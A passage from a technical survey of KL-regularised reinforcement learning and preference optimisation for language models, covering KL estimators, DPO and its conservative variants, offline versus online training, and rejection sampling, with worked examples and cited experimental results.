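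*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient vanishes when the penalised reward varies little across the policy's responses. If the only response with a reward of 1 has a probability of one in a million, the expected gradient is also about one millionth.

Because of the direction of the KL divergence, a policy is penalised only lightly for leaving out responses. Suppose a policy keeps the relative probabilities of π* on most responses but never produces the rest, which have total probability m under π*. Then KL(π || π*) = −log(1 − m). If π* is split evenly between two styles of answer, dropping one of them gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, which lowers the penalised reward by 0.069 at β = 0.1. The opposite divergence, KL(π* || π), would be infinite.

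Still, a policy can be narrow even when it approximates π* accurately. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that π* itself often concentrates its probability, for example when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 between two responses multiplies their probability ratio by 148. Two correct answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β, so if the reference favours one of them by 99 to 1, π* does too.

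These two causes are hard to separate in practice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe a frequent pattern that either could produce: in training on automatically checked answers, single-attempt accuracy rises while the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts falls. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the pursuit of expected reward, which the KL term opposes but does not remove, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. This preserves variety by aiming at a different target from π*.

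### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The exact divergence KL(π || π0) is a sum over all responses, so algorithms estimate it from samples. Three estimators, all from a blog post by John Schulman, are in common use:

- k1 = u
- k2 = u²/2
- k3 = exp(−u) − 1 + u

The average of k1 under π is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. Since exp(−u) = π0/π averages to one under π, k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is never negative and usually has lower variance than k1 when the two policies are close. The average of k2 generally differs from the KL divergence. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3.

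As estimates of a number, k3 looks best and k2 worst. But training uses the gradient, and the ranking changes there. The true gradient has two parts, because π determines both which responses appear and the log-ratio of each one:

∇KL(π || π0) = E[u ∇log π] + E[∇u] = E[u ∇log π].

The second part vanishes because ∇u = ∇log π, which averages to zero. PPO puts k1 in the reward, where it multiplies ∇log π, and so obtains the correct gradient. GRPO instead adds the estimator to the loss and lets software differentiate it. The software treats the samples as fixed and computes only E[∇k], which leaves out the effect of π on which responses appear. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what this gives on fresh samples:

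- For k1, the gradient is E[∇log π] = 0. The penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise.
- For k2, it is E[u ∇log π], exactly the intended gradient, even though k2 is biased as an estimate of the divergence.
- For k3, it is E[(1 − π0/π) ∇log π]. The 1 averages to zero, and the rest is −Σ π0(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π0 || π), the opposite divergence.

Training with k3 as a loss therefore maximises E[r] − β KL(π0 || π). Tang and Munos give the solution as π(y) = β π0(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses, this policy compares with the Gibbs policy as follows.

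| | π*, β = 1 | k3 as loss, β = 1 | π*, β = 0.1 | k3 as loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.837 | 0.789 | 0.004 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.939 | 0.892 |
| Value J | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.546 | 0.524 |

At β = 0.1 the loss in value is modest. The policy keeps 9% of its probability on the worthless response A, since the opposite divergence penalises it for assigning low probability to responses the reference often produces. At β = 1 the policy makes C seven times as likely as the reference does, and its value falls below the untrained reference's 0.055.

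Liu and colleagues explain this behaviour by comparing the factor that multiplies ∇log π, which is u in the intended gradient and 1 − exp(−u) in k3's. If a response is 100 times as likely under π as under π0, the intended factor is 4.6 but k3's is 0.99, so k3 does little to stop π from moving further from π0. If the response is 100 times less likely under π, the factors are −4.6 and −99, so with k3 a single rare sample can cause a huge update. The variance of k3's factor is the chi-squared divergence of π0 from π, which is the average under π of (π0/π − 1)². It can be very large when the policies are far apart.

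*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports the same problem with tokens that have become much less likely under the current policy, and corrects it by multiplying k3 by π/π_old before differentiating. On fresh samples this ratio equals one, but its gradient is ∇log π, which adds the missing term. The factor multiplying ∇log π becomes k3 + 1 − exp(−u), which simplifies to u because the exponentials cancel.

All these derivations treat a response as a single choice, but implementations often sum a separate loss for each token. If u_t is the log-ratio of token t, the full gradient multiplies that token's ∇log π by u_t + u_{t+1} + …, because the token affects everything after it. A token-level k2 loss multiplies it by u_t alone, whereas PPO keeps the later terms because they are part of each token's advantage. When a batch is reused, the samples come from an older policy, and Liu and colleagues note that implementations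 with the penalty in the loss usually omit the necessary correction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each variant needs.

### How much the estimator matters in training

When the policy stays close to the reference, the choice between k2 and k3 may hardly matter, because small KL divergences are nearly equal in both directions. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 as a loss gave similar rewards at each level of divergence, while k1 as a loss reached the same reward only at a higher divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. k3 barely reduced KL(π || π0), a token-level version of the correct gradient reduced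 it steadily, and the full gradient reduced it faster.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model at β = 0.5 on fresh samples. With k1 as a loss, the training curves were nearly the same as those without a penalty, as expected from its zero gradient. Both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference and gave less variable rewards. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also uses k2, because the exponential in k3 becomes unstable when u covers a whole response.

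*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at four values of β, with k1 or k3 placed in either the reward or the loss. Training with k1 in the loss was unstable at several values of β, and training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at all four. The other two arrangements were stable, and k1 in the reward gave more accurate models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions for Qwen, but 16% and 4% for Llama. These results therefore give little indication of whether to expect the larger gain on mathematics or on science.

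Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and high variance. The algebra suggests a more specific cause. With k3 in the reward, the expected gradient of the penalty is

E[k3 ∇log π] = ∇KL(π || π0) − ∇KL(π0 || π).

Training therefore increases the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving responses that the reference produces approaches zero, so the "penalty" can reward the policy for collapsing.

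In asynchronous training, where samples come from a policy several updates old, none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues still found that putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. Putting k1 in the reward again gave the better models.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, disagree about the full gradient, arguing that long chains of reasoning need a token-level penalty in the loss because the full gradient penalises each token for the divergence of all later tokens. With their method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% under GRPO. But the method also replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024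 tokens in their main experiments, and the noise in the summed log-ratios may matter more in longer responses.

These accuracy scores are also indirect evidence about approximation quality, because the most accurate policy may not be the one closest to π*. DeepSeek-AI found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. When an automatic checker supplies a reliable reward, staying close to the reference may bring little benefit, and an estimator that enforces the penalty badly may do little harm. Enforcing the penalty badly is more dangerous when the reward is learned and the policy can exploit it.

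### Q-learning with the language model as the value function

PPO trains a policy and a value network with separate losses. KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the method that Brown and colleagues propose, trains both with a single regression. It relies on the action value Q(s,a), which is the expected penalised reward after choosing token a at prefix s, leaving out the penalty on a itself. For given action values, the best next-token distribution has the Gibbs form:

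π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β),

V(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), summed over the vocabulary.

This is the policy improvement operator applied to one token, with a normaliser that is easy to compute. A single application does not produce π*, because Q is the expected value when the current policy generates the remaining tokens, and improving later tokens changes the value of earlier ones.

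Suppose again that responses A and C begin with the same word, at β = 0.1. The first improvement weights each first word by its average reward under the reference, which cuts the shared word's probability from 91% to 7%. But it also makes C almost certain once the shared word has appeared, which raises that word's action value to 0.549. A second improvement raises the word's probability to 94%, and the policy is then exactly π*. When the values are estimated from samples, the second step is much less certain, because the policy now rarely generates the shared word.

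Learning Q from scratch for every token in the vocabulary would waste what the language model already knows. Brown and colleagues therefore rearrange the Gibbs formula and define

Q(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) + V(s),

where π is the language model and V is a value output added to it. The model's probabilities already sum to one, so V(s) automatically equals the normalising term for this Q. Training starts with π = π0, and any change in Q changes the policy directly.

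With this definition, the error of each token is exactly PPO's δ_t, and the weighted sum of errors is PPO's advantage Â_t. KLQ minimises

(Q(s_t,a_t) − Q_old(s_t,a_t) − Â_t)²,

where Q_old is the action value when the batch was sampled. In other words, each action value should move by the advantage. On the first gradient step, this is a policy-gradient step plus a step on the value network, a link that Brown and colleagues credit to earlier work by Schulman and colleagues. Later steps on the same batch differ. PPO stops rewarding movement when the ratio reaches the clipping limit, whereas KLQ's incentive fades as Q approaches its target.

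Brown and colleagues also prove an equivalence for whole updates. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the advantage by which each action value should move. If every update minimises the squared error exactly, KLQ produces the same sequence of policies as a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a second KL penalty, this one towards the previous policy, with strength

β(1 − α)/α.

This version differs from the usual PPO with such a penalty in the direction of the second KL term and in the value loss. The two penalties are equally strong at α = 0.5, and the second disappears at α = 1, the setting used in all the experiments. The theorem therefore shows that the methods belong to one family, but not that KLQ as tested should behave like the clipped PPO it was compared with.

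The experiments compared KLQ with PPO using Pythia-1B on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and writing the next reply in a conversation (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset). Each run had 75,000 episodes, and both methods used default settings that others had tuned for PPO. On summarisation, both took 5 hours 16 minutes on four A100 processors. On dialogue, KLQ took 4 hours 34 minutes and PPO 4 hours 32 minutes. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, although KLQ sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue during training.

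GPT-4o mini then compared the final responses, and KLQ beat PPO more often than not at every penalty strength on both tasks. Its lead was largest on summarisation with strong penalties. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with each pair of responses shown to the judge in both orders. With 32 independent prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the agreement across settings is weaker evidence than it seems because the same prompts were used at each β. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ may gain from a more principled treatment of the KL penalty. But PPO with k1 in the reward already estimates the correct gradient, apart from the effects of clipping and errors in the value network, so this explanation needs more evidence.

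KLQ may have a clearer advantage in the range of data it could learn from. At the optimum, r(y) − β u(y) equals V at the prompt for every response, regardless of who or what wrote it. So a regression towards this condition could in principle use old samples or human demonstrations, including good responses that the current policy would almost never generate. Brown and colleagues leave this for future work and train KLQ only on fresh samples, as in PPO.

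## Direct preference optimisation and its conservative variants

KLQ trains the policy on its own samples, using the condition that all responses to a prompt have equal penalised rewards at the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduces DPO, which uses the same condition to train the policy on recorded human choices between pairs of responses. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

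### Cancelling the normaliser

Rearranged, the condition gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses. With u(y) again standing for the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), and u* for its value under π*, the difference in reward is

r(y1) − r(y2) = β u*(y1) − β u*(y2).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, so the probability that y1 beats y2 is σ(β u*(y1) − β u*(y2)). DPO puts the trainable policy in place of π* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With yw for the chosen response and yl for the rejected one, the loss is the average over the dataset of

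−log σ(β u(yw) − β u(yl)).

The cancellation holds in the three-response example. At β = 0.1, π* has log-ratios of 4.54 for response C and −5.46 for response A. Their difference of 10, multiplied by β, equals the reward difference of 1.

In effect, the policy is also a reward model, with implicit reward β u(y). Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality, since subtracting β log Z, a harmless constant for each prompt, turns any reward function into an implicit reward.

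A training step uses the log-probabilities of two given responses under two models. The gradient raises log π(yw) and lowers log π(yl), with weight β σ(β u(yl) − β u(yw)). The weight is largest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. In models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### Regressing on reward differences

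A DPO label records which response won but not by how much. When a reward model or an automatic checker supplies numbers, a squared error can use the size of the difference. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, minimise the sum over pairs of

(β [log(π(y)/πt(y)) − log(π(y′)/πt(y′))] − [r(y) − r(y′)])².

Here πt is the current policy and also the reference for the round. It generates y, while y′ comes from πt or from a fixed dataset. If the error is zero on all possible pairs, the new policy is proportional to πt exp(r/β), which is what the policy improvement oracle returns with πt as the reference.

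Because each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the exponents add up. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 produce the Gibbs policy of the original π0 at β = 0.1. Repeated rounds therefore weaken the penalty for leaving π0, unless the reward itself includes one.

No network reaches zero error everywhere, so Gao and colleagues assume only that the mean squared error on each round's own data is at most ε. The expected reward of the best of T policies is then below that of any comparison policy by at most order √(1/T) + √(Cε), where C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that generates y′. The bound is weak for policies whose typical responses are rare in the data.

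Using the size of the reward difference, as REBEL does, gave a modest gain over DPO in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with one round of REBEL on the same pairs, the best and worst of five sampled responses. REBEL won 48.3% of length-controlled comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark, against 44.9% for DPO. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0, and two further rounds of REBEL lowered its score to 30.0.

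### When DPO matches the oracle

Suppose that the trainable policies are exactly the Gibbs policies of the rewards that a reward model could represent. Then DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and passing it to the oracle. This holds for any dataset, because both maximise the same likelihood, DPO over policies and the other over rewards.

DPO is guaranteed to converge to π* for the true reward only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy class contains π*, and the data determine the relative rewards of all responses that π* can produce. Xiong and colleagues show that, even with unlimited comparisons, the loss determines probability ratios only among responses that appear in the data. The data must therefore cover every response that π* can produce.

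Suppose annotators compare A with B any number of times but never see C. At β = 1, DPO learns the correct ratio of B to A and nothing about C. A policy that gives C 99% probability and splits the rest correctly between A and B therefore has the minimum possible loss. It implies that C's reward exceeds A's by about 9.2. If a separate reward model's scores were limited to between 0 and 1, the oracle would give C at most 2.5% probability, however wrong the score for C was.

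Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this contrast formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO needs global coverage, which requires π0 to cover every policy in the class. RLHF with an explicit reward and a KL penalty on fresh samples needs π0 to cover only the policies within some KL distance of it. This weaker condition can still be demanding. With a KL limit of 10 nats, a response with 10% probability under the trained policy can be up to about e^100 times as likely under that policy as under π0.

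DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response, since the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Song and colleagues argue that this shift is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the network generalises from them to better ones. Without such generalisation, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of bad responses.

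Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the recorded preference pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples, which need no labels. On summarisation, HyPO achieved a higher win rate than DPO at a lower KL divergence.

In the summarisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, DPO and PPO reached nearly equal reward-model scores with a 2.8-billion-parameter model (2.40 and 2.37), but DPO drifted further from the reference, with a divergence of 64 nats against PPO's 27. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 54% of the time, compared with 67% for PPO's. At 1.4 billion parameters the divergences were equal and DPO still did worse, so drift can't fully explain its weaker performance.

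Finite data cause a separate problem, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every recorded comparison favours yw over yl, the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference between their log-ratios grows, so training drives π(yl) to zero at any β if the policy is flexible enough. Unanimity is common in small samples, and guaranteed when only one annotator compares each pair. If 80% of people prefer yw, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time.

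Fitting a reward model to unanimous labels also pushes the reward difference towards infinity, but developers regularise the model, so it underfits. Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting helps keep ordinary RLHF close to its reference. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with (β u(yw) − β u(yl) − 1/2)². This is REBEL's loss with π0 as the reference and every reward difference set to 1/2. The target is finite, so β still restrains the policy when the labels are unanimous.

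### Pessimism as a margin

Another way to handle poor coverage is to lower the estimated reward wherever the data leave it uncertain, a principle known as pessimism. Xiong and colleagues analyse it for rewards that are linear in d features φ(x,y). They measure uncertainty by

Γ(x,y) = c √((φ(x,y) − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x,y) − ν)).

The matrix Σ is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences in the recorded pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity. Γ is therefore large when a response differs from the baseline ν in a direction that few comparisons have tested. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and it is usually the average feature vector of π0's responses. The constant c grows like √d and is large enough that Γ bounds the error with high probability.

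The pessimistic policy is the oracle's output for r − Γ, where r is the maximum-likelihood reward. Inverting its Gibbs formula gives

r(y) = β u(y) + Γ(y) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood cancels Z again and leaves the loss

−log σ(β u(yw) − β u(yl) + Γ(yw) − Γ(yl)).

(The paper's main statement of this loss omits the minus sign, but the appendix correctly maximises the log-likelihood.) The new term is a margin for each pair. Suppose the fitted rewards differ by 1, and Γ is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards then need to differ by only 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the policy multiplies the reference odds of the chosen response by e^5 instead of e^10.

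Pessimism deals with the part of an oracle policy π̂'s shortfall that is hard to control, the overrating of its own responses. A pessimistic estimate is, with high probability, never above the true reward measured from the same baseline, so this error cannot add to the shortfall. For any comparison policy π′ in the class, Xiong and colleagues obtain

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 E under π′ of Γ(x,y) − β KL(π′ || π̂).

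The learned policy is worse than π′ by at most twice the average uncertainty about the responses of π′. So the data only need to cover the responses of one good policy rather than the whole response space.

Another version penalises the uncertainty of the policy's average features. Its bound is tighter, and its output is never worse than the baseline policy, however poor the data. But it no longer reduces to calling the oracle with an adjusted reward, so it is harder to approximate with PPO or DPO.

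Nobody has a reliable formula for Γ for neural networks. Xiong and colleagues mention a common substitute, which is to train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores. The margin also affects only responses in the dataset, so it cannot by itself discourage responses outside it. In the theory, the restricted form of the policies extends the pessimism to unseen responses, but a language model trained on the same loss has no such restriction.

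### A penalty on large probability ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, avoid estimating Γ by changing the divergence. When π0 generated the data, the reward error that matters under π satisfies

E under π of |r̂ − r*| ≤ √(Cπ × E under π0 of (r̂ − r*)²),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where Cπ is the average of π/π0 under π. This average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from π0. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits how much the error can grow when the policy moves away from the data.

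KL gives no comparable limit. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1% and scales down all the others equally, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), penalises β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. With z = π/π0, the penalty is β times the average under π0 of f(z) = z log z + (z − 1)²/2. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives, for some constant that depends only on the prompt,

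r(y) = β f′(z) + constant, with f′(z) = z + log z.

For KL alone, the derivative is log z up to a constant, which gives DPO. χPO thus replaces log z with z + log z in the DPO loss, and clips the difference between the two responses to 2Rmax, where Rmax is the largest reward. The KL part is needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to zero, where the equation fails.

The change sharply reduces the largest possible ratio. Ratios average to one under π0, so some response has z ≤ 1 and therefore z + log z ≤ 1. No other response's value of z + log z can be more than Rmax/β higher, so every ratio is at most 1 + Rmax/β. With KL alone, the limit is exp(Rmax/β). For Rmax = 1 and β = 0.1, the change lowers the limit from about 22,000 to 11.

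In the three-response example, the mixed penalty gives these policies:

| | π0 | KL only, β = 0.1 | Mixed, β = 0.1 | Mixed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.004 | 0.573 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.346 | 0.471 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.939 | 0.081 | 0.529 |
| Expected reward | 0.055 | 0.968 | 0.254 | 0.765 |
| Expected reward if C is worthless | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.173 | 0.235 |

The mixed penalty gives up a good deal of reward if the reward model is right about C, but it does far better than the KL penalty if C is worthless. In that second case, the KL penalty still does worse when β is retuned, since its best result at any β is 0.161, near β = 0.22.

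The theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns expected reward without a penalty. It assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty and that implicit rewards differ by at most Vmax. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall from a comparison policy π′ is at most of order

Vmax exp(2Rmax) √(C′ log|Π| / n),

where C′ is the coverage coefficient Cπ for π′, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Only the coverage of π′ appears, whereas bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. The best β depends on C′, which nobody knows in advance, and a β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C′ instead of its square root. The factor exp(2Rmax) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is severe when rewards have a wide range.

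They also construct a problem in which χPO's error falls like 1/√n, while DPO's falls like 1/log n for every choice of β. Halving the error requires four times as much data with χPO, but with DPO it requires squaring the amount of data. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, a popular remedy, fails on the same problem.

In their experiments on Reddit summarisation, the win rates were as follows.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
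|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the standard error when each method uses its best setting. The main advantage of χPO is that its performance degrades much less with long training or a small β, partly because its mixed penalty is stricter than the KL penalty at the same β.

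The strictness may also be a drawback. Since no ratio exceeds 1 + Rmax/β, the exact optimum lies within log(1 + Rmax/β) nats of π0. With β = 0.05, this bound is 3 nats for Rmax = 1 and only 5.3 nats for Rmax = 10. Gao and colleagues' PPO and REBEL summarisers, which had the best win rates, were 27 to 29 nats from their reference.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds a chi-squared penalty to a version of DPO that uses numerical ratings and proves a similar guarantee. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to private and corrupted labels. A reference model does not indicate uncertainty well when other models generated the responses in the dataset. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses this case with a bound that depends on how well the actual data distribution covers the optimal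 policy.

It is debatable whether the KL-penalised problem needs pessimism at all, though pessimism matters most when the penalty is weak. Since the KL penalty also bounds the probability ratio, data from π0 always cover the oracle's output to some extent, and greedy estimation works if the number of samples is exponential in Rmax/β. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that this requirement can be a real limitation. With observed rewards, a small β and many rarely seen actions, the greedy estimator can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, even though the data cover the optimal policy well.

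### What fresh comparisons add

Pessimism helps a learner use a fixed dataset well, but it cannot show that an untested response is good. Xiong and colleagues therefore also study a learner that collects new human comparisons in batches. In each round, a main policy applies the oracle to the reward fitted on all the data so far. A second policy, the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair. It maximises uncertainty relative to the main policy, but β times its KL divergence from the main policy must not exceed that uncertainty. The expected information therefore limits how far the enhancer can move from the main policy.

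With this explicit exploration, some round produces a policy within ε of the optimum after about

d²/(γ²ε²)

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Here γ is the slope of the sigmoid at B, the largest allowed size of the reward's weight vector, so it shrinks exponentially as B grows. The bound needs no offline dataset, and coverage does not appear in it. The number of rounds is only about d, because each batch contains about d/(γ²ε²) comparisons.

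If a diverse offline dataset exists, a simpler scheme draws the second response from a fixed reference policy. It needs about (d² + dC²)/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where C measures how well the offline data cover the difference between π* and that reference. This estimate assumes similar amounts of old and new data, as in the Llama 2 project, which had 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. The new data also improve coverage near π*, because the policies that generate them approach it.

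In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) improve the dependence on ε. Their algorithm uses optimistic reward estimates and needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε), again without a coverage condition. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 1/(βε) is 1,000, while 1/ε² is 10,000. The result is for numerical rewards, though they expect it to extend to preferences.

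The enhancer is as hard to implement as the pessimistic margin because both depend on the same uncertainty estimate. Developers instead use cruder sources of variety, such as checkpoints from different stages of training, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several samples. Xiong and colleagues do the same in their experiments.

### Offline against online training

Most experimental comparisons use "online" in a weaker sense. The policy generates new responses during training, but a fixed reward model or checker labels them, so no new human judgements are collected. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of fresh responses by varying how often the generating model receives the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with an answer checker, and on user requests with a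 reward model.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved only part of the available gain. Updating the generator once every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as fully online training, so the responses need not come from the latest model. DPO also did about as well as GRPO once it had newer responses, which suggests that its weakness offline is mostly due to its data.

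A small experiment in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) illustrates the coverage problem. The model had to produce audio settings in a fixed format. Offline DPO broke the format when β was low, while online GRPO kept to it in every test, even with no KL penalty. GRPO received a reward of −1 whenever it generated malformed output, but DPO received no supervision on outputs outside its offline preference pairs.

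Online training also takes more compute, and its advantage depends on the model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on grade-school mathematics. At 0.5 billion parameters, an online GRPO variant was slightly less accurate than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion, it was the most accurate method at 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for DPO. The paper's explanation is that the larger model solves enough problems to learn from its own successes. None of 20 modified DPO losses was significantly better than the original at the larger size, which is further evidence that the data matter more than the form of the loss.

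Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes the advantage of iterative DPO largely to the explicit preference model that labels each new batch, rather than to the fresh responses themselves. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, first trains such a model and then distils its preference probabilities into the policy. It performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time.

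This explanation fits the problem of unanimous labels, since a probability such as 0.8 gives the policy a finite target. It does not easily explain the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose offline runs performed much worse than their online runs despite using the same reward model or checker. An explicit model seems to help, but it has to score responses similar to those the trained policy will generate.

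A different defence is that a fixed dataset gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO improved its score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO with the same external reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the policy increasingly exploits the reward model's biases. This is plausible because the reward model must score increasingly unusual responses during online training, but the experiment does not separate the effect of exploitation from that of the higher variance in the online runs.

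*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the policy's own samples are the best training data. Reaching the exact optimum would take infinitely many comparisons, so the value of a real dataset depends on how well it represents a much larger one. The current policy's samples may be too narrow to represent it well.

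The expense of online training can also be a reason to choose DPO, especially for agents that carry out long research tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) generates all the attempts once, with the supervised model. A language model scores them, and the two best attempts at each task are each paired with the two worst, giving four pairs. DPO then trains the model on about 21,000 such pairs without further interaction.

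## Rejection sampling in stages

The experiments on offline and online DPO suggest that the source of the responses matters more than the form of the loss. With a reward model, a developer can also draw training responses from the Gibbs policy. Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951, does this exactly without computing the normaliser.

Let R be the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. The sampler draws a response y from π0 and keeps it with probability

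exp((r(y) − R)/β).

Otherwise it discards y and draws again. The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, so the kept responses follow π*. (The Llama 2 report and many other papers use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, which draws n responses and keeps the best.)

### The price of exact samples

The average acceptance rate is exp(−R/β) Z. This equals one divided by the coverage coefficient if π0 can produce a response with reward R. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the sampler always keeps C, but it keeps B with probability 0.0067 and A with probability 0.000045. The overall rate is 0.0106, so the sampler needs about 94 draws on average for each response it keeps. At β = 1, the rate is 0.396, and it needs about 2.5 draws.

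Xiong and colleagues write the acceptance rate as exp(−gap/β). With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the rate is about 0.00004, or more than 20,000 draws for each kept response. They loosely describe the gap as the difference in reward between the average sample and the best one. In the running example that difference is 0.945, which would give a rate of 0.00008, over a hundred times too low. The formula is exact when the gap is R − β log Z, which is 0.454 here. The figure of 0.00004 is therefore right for prompts where nearly every response scores a full unit below the best and the better ones are extremely rare.

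The sampler also needs a value for R. If R is too high by 0.5 at β = 0.1, the samples are still exact but take 148 times as many draws. If R is too low, the sampler accepts all responses with rewards above R at the same rate, and the samples no longer follow π*. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem in diffusion models, where a loose bound on the reward makes plain rejection sampling infeasible at low temperatures. Its method learns a baseline that sets the acceptance probabilities adaptively.

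### RSO and the fixed budget

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) combined rejection sampling with DPO in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They argue that estimating π* by maximum likelihood calls for preference pairs drawn from π*, whereas DPO's usual dataset contains responses from a mixture of other models. The source of the pairs would not matter with unlimited data covering every response, but with limited data it helps to compare responses that π* is likely to produce.

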